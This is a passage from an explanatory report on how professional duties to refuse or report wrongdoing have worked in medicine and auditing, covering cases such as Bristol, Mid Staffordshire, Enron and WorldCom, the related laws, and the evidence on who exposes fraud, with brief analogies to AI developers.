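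Managers can also use the threat of losing a licence to discourage doctors from speaking up. In September 2026, the Thirlwall Inquiry found that doctors at Lucy Letby's hospital who had raised concerns about her, a nurse convicted in 2023 of murdering babies, had been threatened with referral to the GMC, according to *GMC referral 'must never be used as a weapon', says regulator* (Lowden, 2026). The GMC called this "deeply concerning". It had warned against such threats before, and other inquiries had found similar treatment of doctors. AI researchers have a small advantage here, because they have no licence for a manager to threaten.

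### How many doctors report a dangerous colleague

The best-known American evidence comes from *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, JAMA, 2010), which reports a 2009 survey of doctors in seven specialties. Of the 3,500 doctors sampled at random, 2,938 were eligible, and 1,891 of those (64%) replied.

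Of those who replied, 64% completely agreed that doctors should report all significantly impaired or incompetent colleagues. "Impaired" here means unable to practise safely because of illness, alcohol or drugs. The researchers counted only complete agreement because the AMA code and many state laws make no exceptions. Some of the remaining 36% therefore accepted the duty with reservations.

In the previous three years, 309 doctors, or 17%, had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague where they worked. Of these, 67% had reported the most recent case to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority. The survey also asked all 309 whether they had kept quiet for particular reasons during those three years.

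| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Fear of retribution | 12% |
| It was not their responsibility | 10% |
| The colleague would be punished excessively | 9% |

These percentages look small because they include the doctors who did report. Only about 105 of the 309 had not reported their most recent case. If those 105 included all 58 doctors who thought someone else was dealing with the problem, the 58 made up more than half of the group. But some of the 58 may have reported their latest case after ignoring an earlier one.

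Doctors in larger organisations were more likely to report their colleague. After adjustment for other differences, 76% of those in hospitals had done so, compared with 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors. Hospitals may have clearer procedures, and a doctor in a small practice may depend on the colleague for referrals. Graduates of foreign medical schools reported much less often than American graduates (45% against 73%), and DesRoches and colleagues suggested that they might feel more vulnerable to retaliation.

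The true reporting rate is probably below 67%, because people don't like to admit that they failed in a duty. Some of the unreported colleagues may also have been competent, since the survey relied on respondents' judgement. More importantly for organisations, the survey combined internal and external reports and did not cover what happened afterwards. Telling a hospital that a surgeon drinks is also easier than telling it that its own policy is dangerous, because the hospital can solve the first problem by removing one person and has good reason to do so.

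### What happened when Australia made reporting compulsory

Since 2010, Australian law has required doctors, nurses and other registered health practitioners to report to the national regulator, Ahpra, any colleague who practises while intoxicated, commits sexual misconduct, or endangers the public through an impairment or a significant departure from professional standards. Employers have the same duty. Practitioners who fail to report may face disciplinary action, and those who report in good faith are protected from civil and criminal liability. Practitioners do not have to report if they reasonably believe that Ahpra already knows.

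Australia required people to report concerns about health practitioners, protected whistleblowers and penalised those who stayed silent. *Mandatory reports of concerns about the health, performance and conduct of health practitioners* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2014), the first study of the law, analysed 819 compulsory reports over 14 months. The rate was about 18 reports per 10,000 practitioners a year. It varied almost fivefold between states and territories, which suggests that many practitioners either did not know about the duty or ignored it. Colleagues and employers each made 46% of the reports.

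The study also suggested that the law had done little to reduce deference to doctors. Nurses often see doctors' mistakes, yet only 3% of all reports were by nurses about doctors, and doctors reported nurses more than twice as often. Bismark and colleagues could not tell whether the law had increased reporting, because Australia had changed much of its system for regulating health practitioners at the same time.

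A larger study, *Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* (Bismark, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, January 2026), examined ten years of reports that doctors were too ill or otherwise impaired to practise safely. Over that period, the regulator received such reports about 1,258 of 112,677 doctors, or 1.1%. American estimates suggest that about 3% of doctors become impaired every year, so Australians probably left many cases unreported, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of impairment. Only 31% of the reports were compulsory. The rest came from people who had no legal duty to report, or whose duty did not cover the case.

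Of the 1,708 reports that had reached a final decision, 61% led to no further action and about 21% to restrictions on the doctor's practice. Thirteen reports, under 1%, led to the doctor's removal from practice. A report that led to no action may still have been justified, since the doctor may have recovered or already have been receiving treatment. One of the study's authors had run Ahpra during the period, but the figures come from routine records and do not make the system look especially good.

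Compulsory reporting has since grown. Ahpra received 1,542 compulsory reports about all health professions in 2024–25, 32% more than the year before, according to Lander & Rogers' *Regulatory update*, a law firm's summary of the agency's annual report. Total reports rose by about 19%. Meanwhile, the regulator has become much more reluctant to suspend ill practitioners. *Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency statement to NWMPHN July 2026* (2026), by Ahpra, reports 373 immediate suspensions for mainly health reasons in 2022 and 24 in 2024. The agency hopes to work with sick practitioners and their workplaces instead, and it stresses that the threshold for a compulsory report is high.

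The Australian law shows that a legal duty can produce a steady flow of reports, some of which lead to action. But nearly all of that action is against individual practitioners, and the studies do not show hospitals changing how they operate because someone reported them.

### Why two doctors could stop an execution in California

Refusals have sometimes had a much more direct effect on what an institution did. In 2006, California executed prisoners with three drugs: a barbiturate to make them unconscious, a drug to paralyse them and one to stop the heart. If the barbiturate failed, the prisoner could be in severe pain but unable to move or speak. New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported a finding that 43% of executed prisoners had not received enough barbiturate to ensure they were unconscious, although critics disputed whether blood samples taken after death could show this.

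California planned to execute Michael Morales, a convicted murderer, on February 21, 2006. A week earlier, Judge Jeremy Fogel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied his request for a halt in *Morales v. Hickman* (2006), but only on condition that the state change its procedure. It had to either use sedatives alone or have an anaesthesiologist make sure that Morales was unconscious, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Change in Lethal Injections Ordered*.

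Officials had first proposed that the prison warden, who had no medical training, decide whether Morales was unconscious, according to Human Rights Watch. Fogel rejected the idea, and the state found two anaesthesiologists willing to attend. But an appeals court opinion on February 19 suggested that the anaesthesiologists might have to intervene personally if Morales woke up. They withdrew hours before the scheduled execution. "What is being asked of us now is ethically unacceptable," they wrote in a statement quoted by American Medical News (2006).

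The AMA's rule forbids even monitoring a prisoner, but these doctors had agreed to do that. They refused only when they thought they might have to help kill him. Their names never became public, so it is hard to say how much the code, the reminders doctors received about it or their own consciences contributed to their refusal.

Later that day, Fogel allowed the state to go ahead using only a barbiturate, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman* records. But he required someone licensed to give intravenous injections to administer it. The state could not find a willing person before the execution warrant expired at midnight.

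After hearings that autumn, Fogel ruled in December 2006 that the state's procedure could lead to unconstitutional executions. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty years since the last scheduled execution in California*, he later described "a disconnect" between what the courts and the anaesthesiologists had expected of the doctors' role. California has not executed anyone since. In 2010, it tried to execute Albert Greenwood Brown under a revised procedure, but the courts intervened and the state's supply of the drug was about to expire. Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in March 2019.

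The anaesthesiologists' refusal almost certainly prevented Morales's execution that night, and the delay gave the judge time to hear evidence about the procedure. Courts, drug shortages and a governor caused most of the delay over the next two decades. Even on the first night, the refusal mattered only because the judge had insisted on a qualified person rather than accepting the warden.

### How other states went ahead

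In a similar case in 2006, a federal judge ordered Missouri to involve a qualified anaesthesiologist in its executions. Officials wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists, and none agreed to help. But an appeals court removed the requirement in 2007, so the state no longer needed an anaesthesiologist, and it resumed executions in 2009. In 2008, the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's method of lethal injection, which did not rely on an anaesthesiologist. That ruling made it harder for prisoners elsewhere to win an order like Fogel's.

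States that wanted medical help with executions could usually find it. The surgeon Atul Gawande, quoted in *Is Participation in Executions Ethical for Medical Professionals?*, wrote in 2006 that states recognised doctors' and nurses' right to refuse but had still found people willing to take part. He located 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions. A state needs only a few willing professionals, so refusals by nearly all doctors may not stop an execution.

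A licensing board can reduce the number of doctors willing to take part in executions by threatening their careers. North Carolina executed 27 people between 2000 and 2006. In January 2007, its medical board cited the AMA's rule and announced that it might discipline doctors who did more than attend an execution, and executions stopped. State law required a doctor to be present, and prison officials wanted one to monitor the prisoner as well.

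Medical boards can enforce a professional duty to refuse only as far as lawmakers allow. North Carolina's prison authorities sued the state's medical board, and in 2009 the state Supreme Court ruled four to three that the board could not discipline doctors for taking part in executions. The legislature had required a doctor to be present, and the majority held that the board, which the legislature had also created, could not undermine that requirement. Georgia's legislature had already forbidden challenges to the licences of medical staff who take part in executions.

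The medical board's threat probably explains why doctors were hard to find for North Carolina's executions in 2007, but it can't explain much of the delay after the board lost its case in 2009. Other lawsuits, over the drugs and over racial bias in death sentences, were also holding up executions, so the board deserves less credit for ending them than some people give it. In 2015, the legislature made doctors easier to replace by allowing nurses and other medical staff to monitor executions.

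A professional body can still impose a penalty that the state does not control. In 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology said it would revoke the certification of members who took part in lethal injections, as KevinMD noted. Certification is not a licence, but many hospitals require it, so an anaesthesiologist who helps with an execution may lose hospital work worth far more than the state could pay her.

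### The psychologists at Guantánamo

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American psychologists advised military interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp in Cuba. In 2005, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) concluded that such work could be ethical. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, took the opposite view. In May 2006, the American Psychiatric Association told its members not to participate directly in interrogations, and the American Medical Association adopted a similar rule the following month. The Pentagon then said it would try to use psychologists instead of psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' refusal had changed who advised the interrogators, but psychologists, whose rules were weaker, were available to replace them.

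In a 2008 referendum, 59% of APA members who voted supported barring psychologists from working at sites that violated international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for independent human rights groups. The APA's leaders did not treat the result as an enforceable ethics rule, and psychologists stayed at Guantánamo.

In 2014, the American Psychological Association (APA) hired the lawyer David Hoffman to investigate its conduct. His report, published in July 2015, concluded that APA officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's ethics rules from restricting interrogators. Several people he criticised disputed this and sued for defamation. A month after the report, the APA's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations.

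By the end of 2015, the general who oversaw Guantánamo had ordered psychologists out of a wide range of roles involving detainees. In January 2016, a senior Pentagon official asked the APA to reconsider its ban. The request is good evidence that the ban itself changed what the military did, since the Pentagon evidently wanted to keep its psychologists. The Pentagon had more reason to comply than California's prison officials did, because military psychologists need state licences and could have faced ethics complaints if they had stayed. It also could no longer turn to the psychiatrists whom the psychologists had replaced.

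But the ban came more than a decade after the harshest interrogations, and interrogators could still question detainees without a psychologist's involvement or approval. Discipline of individuals was also weak. James Mitchell, a psychologist who helped design the CIA's interrogation programme, had left the APA, so the association could not expel him. The Texas licensing board dismissed a complaint against him in 2011. The APA's rule did change the Pentagon's staffing, but the association had spent the previous decade helping to make that staffing possible.

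### Bristol: five years of warnings

A harmful practice can continue for a long time when staff have duties to object but cannot stop the work, as has happened in English hospitals. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at Bristol Royal Infirmary, became worried in about 1990 that too many babies were dying after heart surgery. He wrote to the hospital's chief executive, collected figures on deaths and raised his concerns with colleagues.

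In January 1995, staff met to discuss whether to operate on Joshua Loveday, an 18-month-old boy. Bolsin opposed the operation, but the others decided to go ahead, and Joshua died. The hospital brought in outside experts only after his death. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies under one had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical unit. Bolsin struggled to find another suitable job in Britain and moved to Australia.

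In 1998 the GMC struck off James Wisheart, one of the surgeons, and John Roylance, the chief executive, and restricted another surgeon's practice. Roylance argued that he had been working as a manager, but he was a registered doctor, and both the GMC and the court that heard his appeal held that he still had a doctor's duty to protect patients. This is one of the few cases in which a licensing body has punished the person at the top of an organisation for ignoring a professional's warning, and the GMC could do so only because Roylance happened to be a doctor.

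Hospital chief executives do not need a medical licence, and many don't have one. If a manager without a licence had ignored Bolsin, the GMC could not have punished them. The punishment also came more than three years after Joshua's death, so it could influence only later managers.

### Mid Staffordshire: warnings without an audience

By 2005, the GMC had spent a decade telling doctors to act if a colleague endangered patients. Yet between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, went without basic care. Some lay in soiled sheets or could not reach their water. The trust had cut staff while trying to save money and qualify for greater independence from the government.

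Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department at Mid Staffordshire, filed nearly 100 incident reports, and some doctors also complained. But the public inquiry led by Robert Francis found that the hospital's senior doctors had not pressed their concerns hard enough, and that managers and outside regulators had missed or dismissed many warnings. *Raising concerns*, guidance from MDDUS, a British organisation that advises doctors on legal problems, is therefore only partly right to cite Mid Staffordshire as an example of what can happen when people do not speak up.

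No individual at Stafford could have stopped the harm by refusing one clearly improper task. A nurse who walked out of an understaffed ward would have left her patients worse off. Bolsin could at least object to a particular operation, and the California anaesthesiologists could leave without endangering anyone. When harm comes from many small shortages, a duty to refuse does little to prevent it, and staff have to rely on others to act on their reports.

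### Have England's reforms made a difference?

Francis's 2013 report led to a legal duty of candour, which has applied to NHS hospitals since November 2014. When a safety incident seriously harms a patient, the hospital must tell the patient or family and apologise. The duty applies to the organisation, so a hospital can breach it even if every doctor and nurse follows their professional code.

Enforcement has been light. The first prosecution, in 2020, cost University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust £12,565, mostly in legal costs. Many respondents to a government review, which reported its evidence in 2024, thought hospitals followed the duty inconsistently. The duty also begins only after an incident, so while it may encourage hospitals to be more careful, it gives staff no way to stop an operation beforehand.

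A second review by Francis, in 2015, led NHS organisations to appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who help staff raise concerns and make sure somebody considers them. In 2023–24, guardians recorded more than 32,000 cases, about a fifth of which involved patient safety. More cases could mean that staff trust the guardians, that hospitals have become worse, or that there are more guardians to record them. Aled Jones and colleagues evaluated the scheme in 2022 and found that hospitals gave guardians very different amounts of time and support.

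Whether staff expect their employer to act is a more useful measure. In recent NHS staff surveys, about six in ten staff said they felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. Neither share has risen much. In July 2025, the government said it would close the national office that supports guardians but keep the guardians.

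According to the GMC (2025), more than one in five trainee doctors said they hesitated to escalate concerns about patient care. The regulator was then starting its first major review of its guidance on raising concerns since 2012. A later GMC analysis found that trainees in maternity care were more reluctant than others to escalate concerns and reported more burnout and sleep deprivation (Fitness to Practise News, *GMC analysis highlights burnout, workload pressures and speaking-up concerns among maternity doctors*, 2026). Trainees have an explicit duty to raise concerns and legal protection when they do, and they risk their licence if they don't, but they still depend on senior colleagues for their training and their next job.

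## Why can an auditor's refusal stop a company, and how often does it?

A company whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must publish accounts every year, with an independent accounting firm's opinion on whether they are fair. Unlike Stafford Hospital, which could carry on as before while its nurses complained, a listed company cannot continue for long without that opinion. The exchange can stop trading in its shares, lenders can often demand early repayment, and selling new shares to the public becomes very difficult.

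### Employed accountants and outside auditors

A company's own accountants record its transactions and prepare its accounts. If one of them refuses to make a false entry, her manager can make it himself or ask another accountant to. Internal auditors, who are also employees, check the company's records and controls for its managers and directors, but the company does not legally need their approval to publish its accounts.

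An outside auditor belongs to a separate accounting firm. If the accounts are wrong and the company will not correct them, the firm can state in an adverse opinion that they are wrong, decline to give an opinion, or resign. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, generally does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion, and any of these steps leaves the company without the audit opinion it needs.

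In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The shares fell by about a third on the day the news came out. The company was already late with its annual report and risked being delisted from Nasdaq. A board committee found no evidence of fraud but recommended a new chief financial officer. Super Micro hired another firm, BDO, which gave the accounts a clean opinion, and the company filed them in February 2025, on the last day Nasdaq allowed.

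Ernst & Young's refusal delayed the accounts for months, but it could not stop the company once another qualified firm was willing to sign. Finding a second auditor is harder than finding a second engineer because the company must tell the public when its auditor leaves. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) explains that the notice must describe any disagreements over accounting in the previous two years, and any warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The replacement therefore starts with some idea of what the previous firm would not accept.

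### What Section 10A requires

Auditors also have a duty to report. Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it applies when an auditor comes across signs that a client has broken any law. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
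2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable. It also makes sure that the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts, knows about it.
3. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has put things right in good time, and this failure would probably justify a non-standard opinion or a resignation.
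4. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It can resign, but it still has to send the report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by the end of Tuesday or from the auditor by the end of Wednesday. This is far more definite than the engineers' clause on being overruled, because an auditor knows whom to tell and by when, and must still tell them even if it resigns. Investors and others cannot sue the firm over the findings in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules, and the SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one.

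However, the short deadlines apply only after the first three steps, which have no fixed time limit. Each of those steps depends on the auditor's judgement of what is likely, material or timely. If managers take adequate action before the third step, the auditor may never report the matter to the SEC.

The duty also belongs to the accounting firm. A junior auditor who finds a suspicious payment has to persuade the partner in charge before the firm reports anything.

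### Twenty-nine reports in seven years

Auditors rarely take their concerns as far as the SEC. GAO, the investigative office of Congress now called the Government Accountability Office, counted 29 Section 10A reports between 1996, when the rule took effect, and May 15, 2003. Six came in the first four years and 23 in the next three and a half, or about seven a year. Companies filed about 2,800 notices of a change of auditor in fiscal year 2002. Most such changes have innocent explanations, and many of that year's probably came from clients of Arthur Andersen, which was collapsing, but seven reports a year is still very few.

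The reports that did arrive received attention. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated all of them.

| What happened to the company | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| SEC investigation still open | 10 |
| SEC brought an action | 8 |
| SEC closed the matter without formal action | 11 |

Some of the companies in the last group had no significant assets left or had gone out of business. Others had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC. So the authority's response was fairly strong here, although it was a weak point in the earlier illustration of reporting.

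The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, thought the count was low most likely because managers or directors usually acted once an auditor raised a problem. If so, the small number of reports is a sign that the threat of reporting works. But the AICPA had not studied the question and had an obvious interest in the answer. The SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for allegedly failing to report illegal acts, one for every four reports it received. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC.

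GAO's count doesn't show how many companies corrected their accounts because an auditor threatened to escalate. There could be thousands. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily update the count.

### Enron: the auditor who depended on the client

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships run by its chief financial officer, and the firm approved the accounts.

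Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions, objected to Enron's treatment of some of these deals. The team on the Enron account went ahead against the group's advice. In March 2001, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen removed him from any role in the Enron audit. A month earlier, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it.

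Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which seems too little for a firm to risk its existence over. But Enron was the main client of David Duncan, the partner who led the audit, and losing it would have badly damaged his career. The law gave the firm the power to refuse, and the firm left much of that power to Duncan, who had the most to lose by using it. Bass was willing to object, but the audit opinion didn't need his signature.

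Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president and accountant often called the company's whistleblower, raised her concern internally but did not report it outside the company. In August 2001, she warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay asked a law firm that had worked on some of the deals to look into it, and the lawyers recommended no wider investigation. The public learned of her warning only after Enron's bankruptcy.

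### WorldCom: internal auditors with someone to tell

At the telephone company WorldCom, employees whose signatures were not required exposed a fraud. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported mainly to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who was directing the fraud. WorldCom paid other companies to use their telephone lines, an ordinary running cost, but recorded much of the expense as investment. This spread the cost over many years and made current profits look much larger.

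Cooper's team found the entries in the spring of 2002. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit, but she went to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the board's audit committee, and to KPMG, which had just replaced Andersen as outside auditor. The committee asked Sullivan to justify the entries, and his explanation didn't satisfy KPMG. On June 25, the board fired him and the company announced that it had misstated about $3.8 billion. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the following month, and investigators eventually put the fraud at about $11 billion.

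Cooper succeeded partly because she could prove her case. She had ledger entries and an accounting rule to compare them with, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had only an uncertain forecast of how rubber seals would behave in the cold. She could also go to people who outranked Sullivan, and the outside auditor had no past opinion of its own to defend. A director who ignored her in June 2002, six months after Enron's bankruptcy, would have been taking a serious personal risk.

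Lower-level accountants at WorldCom had known about false entries for much longer. Betty Vinson and Troy Normand considered resigning in late 2000, after their superiors told them to adjust the figures, but Sullivan persuaded them to stay. Vinson kept making false entries for over a year and later went to prison for five months. Her refusal might have delayed the fraud only until a colleague took over, but she could also have told the audit committee about it, when the sums were far smaller than when Cooper reported it in 2002.

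### What Congress changed in 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month after WorldCom's announcement. Much of the act concerns auditors' dependence on their clients, whose executives had generally chosen the auditor. The main changes appear alongside Section 10A in the U.S. Code.

| What could weaken a refusal | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Executives choose and pay the auditor | An audit committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees it |
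| The auditor also sells the client other services | The auditor may not provide bookkeeping, systems design, management and several other services |
| The lead partner grows too close to the client | The partner must leave the account after five years |
| Auditors hope for a job with the client | A firm may not audit a company if one of its top finance executives worked on the audit in the previous year |
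| Employees can complain only to their managers | The audit committee must have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints |

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC, to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and discipline them.

These rules make it harder for an executive to punish an auditor, but refusing can still cost the audit firm money. The client pays the firm's fees, and the firm loses them if it resigns, no matter who approves the payments. Anyone designing audits of AI developers will face the same problem.

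The complaint channel lets employees bypass a manager like Sullivan. The audit committee must have a way to receive and handle complaints about accounting and auditing matters. But this rule does not require employees to use the channel, so most staff can escalate a concern without being obliged to.

Section 806 of the act bars a listed company, including any AI lab that has gone public, from firing, demoting or harassing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. She can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and she can win back her job and lost pay. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee need not prove that her employer meant to retaliate, only that her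 report contributed to its decision.

In its early years, this protection was weaker in practice than the statute suggests. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined the first three years of cases and found that employees won only 3.6% of them at the initial stage. Some complaints were no doubt weak, and officials rejected others on technical grounds, such as missing the deadline, then only 90 days. Even so, an accountant who knew these figures would have had little reason to rely on the law.

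Lawyers have a stronger duty to report wrongdoing than most employees. Under SEC rules that took effect in 2003, a lawyer representing a listed company who finds evidence of a serious breach of securities law must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If she doesn't receive an appropriate response in a reasonable time, she must report it to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the whole board. She may then, but doesn't have to, tell the SEC in some circumstances, such as to prevent substantial financial harm to investors. The SEC considered requiring lawyers to resign and notify it in the worst cases, but did not adopt the idea after lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them.

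### The international code: a right to report

The scandals also led to changes in accountants' professional ethics. The *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) says regulators worried that the duty of confidentiality kept accountants from reporting crimes to the authorities, and that auditors who suspected a crime simply resigned. IESBA spent six years on its response, a standard on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR) that took effect in July 2017.

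NOCLAR covers all professional accountants, including those employed by companies. It applies to matters such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, and to breaches of environmental or public health law that may be fundamental to the business. An accountant must first understand what has happened and discuss it with the right people. She then advises managers or directors to correct, prevent or disclose it. If their response is inadequate, she considers whether the public interest requires further action. As under Section 10A, resigning does not replace the other steps.

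Under NOCLAR, though, an accountant may tell an outside authority but usually does not have to. IESBA lists factors for her to consider, including how serious the harm is, whether any authority can act, whether the law would protect her from liability and retaliation, and whether anyone might physically attack her. A 2012 draft would have required auditors to report some suspected crimes. According to IESBA, most groups that commented had significant concerns about whether the proposals could work.

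The standard requires less of a junior employee than of an auditor or a finance director. IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 8 of 12 NOCLAR for PAIBs*, a guide from the global accountancy federation, discusses a clerk who notices a problem in a file. She should raise it with her immediate superior, or with the next level up if her superior is involved. If a breach is about to happen and would cause substantial harm, she may go straight to an authority.

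National bodies have adopted different versions. Under guidance from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, auditors must disclose if they conclude that doing so is in the public interest, even if no law requires it. But in the United States, AICPA's rules generally do not let accountants disclose a client's confidential information without consent unless the law requires it. An American accountant who finds dangerous pollution while giving a private company tax advice may therefore have no right under her code to tell a regulator.

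### The unfinished American proposal

In June 2023, the PCAOB proposed that auditors of listed companies do much more to look for illegal acts that could materially affect the accounts. Its existing standard, inherited from the AICPA, is over thirty years old. Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* describes resistance from audit firms and a letter-writing campaign by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body. Critics argued that auditors are not lawyers and that the extra work would be very expensive.

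According to *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (Ho, 2024), a PCAOB spokesperson said in November 2024 that the board would take no further action on the subject that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reports that new leaders then dropped nearly all of the previous board's pending projects. In June 2026, however, the PCAOB asked the public whether it should look at illegal acts again. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) supported a project on them, which suggests that the industry expects a milder approach this time.

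The project is now on the PCAOB's active agenda. *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* describes it as an effort to modernise the old standard and consider aligning it with Section 10A. In November 2026, staff were still working out a plan and had no date for a proposal. The board expects to consider a separate proposal on auditors' independence in early 2027.

Meanwhile, the regulator has been punishing auditors less. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the regulator brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025 and that its fines fell by about half, to $17.6 million. An auditor's independence depends partly on fear of the regulator, so a long decline in enforcement could make the required signature a weaker check on companies even if Congress doesn't change the law.

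### Who actually exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on how often auditors speak up comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2010. The three economists started with shareholder lawsuits against American companies from 1996 to 2004. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets and excluded cases that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, which left 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who first exposed it.

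The company's own management or board had revealed 64 of the frauds. The shares below are for the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators, such as the aviation authority | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Financial analysts and a few smaller groups account for the rest. The ranking depends on crediting whoever started the chain of events, so Dyck and colleagues attributed Enron's exposure to the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Watkins. When they gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the auditors' share fell to 7% and the journalists' rose to 24%.

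Auditors had direct access to the books and a legal duty to report, but they exposed fewer frauds than people with neither. This does not prove that auditors usually failed, because the sample leaves out every case in which an auditor made a company correct its figures before publication. In all 152 cases, the fraud had either got past the auditor at least once or started since the last audit. Auditors also check accounts against documents that the company supplies, and a careful fraudster can supply false ones.

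The study provides good evidence that auditors lose business when they expose fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14–15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light some other way. The company initiated the change in 91% of the cases where a whistleblowing auditor lost the account. Dyck and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that these auditors won extra clients for their honesty.

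Suppose a client pays its auditor $50 million a year, close to what Enron paid, and exposing the client's fraud raises the chance of losing the account by 35 percentage points. The expected loss is $17.5 million for each year the relationship would have lasted, or $87.5 million over five years. If staying silent would cost the firm $1 billion once somebody else uncovered the fraud, silence is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below about 9%. These numbers are only illustrative, but reducing what the auditor loses by speaking and increasing what it risks by staying silent could both strengthen a refusal.

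The reforms of 2002 attempted both, and auditors' behaviour seems to have changed. Of the frauds that came to light, auditors exposed 6% before Sarbanes-Oxley and 24% afterwards. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to independent audit committees, new checks on companies' internal controls or the fear of ending up like Andersen. Their data also end in 2004, when that fear was still fresh. Employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, so the new protection against retaliation did not visibly make them more willing to come forward.

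### What rewards add to protection

Among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Protection might restore a job, but it does little about colleagues' hostility or other employers' reluctance to hire someone known for reporting.

Money can compensate for some of that. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so these rewards are often available in healthcare fraud cases. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the sample but only 14% of those in other industries. Three employees had already received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

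Dyck and colleagues checked some other explanations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, and the healthcare effect remained after they allowed for how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also had a lower share of frivolous lawsuits, so rewards did not seem to produce many false accusations. But judging by the percentages, the sample included only about 20 healthcare frauds, so a handful of different cases could have changed the result noticeably.

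In 2010, Congress extended rewards to securities fraud in general. A whistleblower whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money collected. In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to this kind of reward with companies that similar state laws already covered, and found that accounting fraud became less likely in the first group. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since anything that affected all companies in 2010 would have affected both groups. However, researchers have to estimate undiscovered fraud from patterns in the accounts.

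### Whether reports improve a company's conduct

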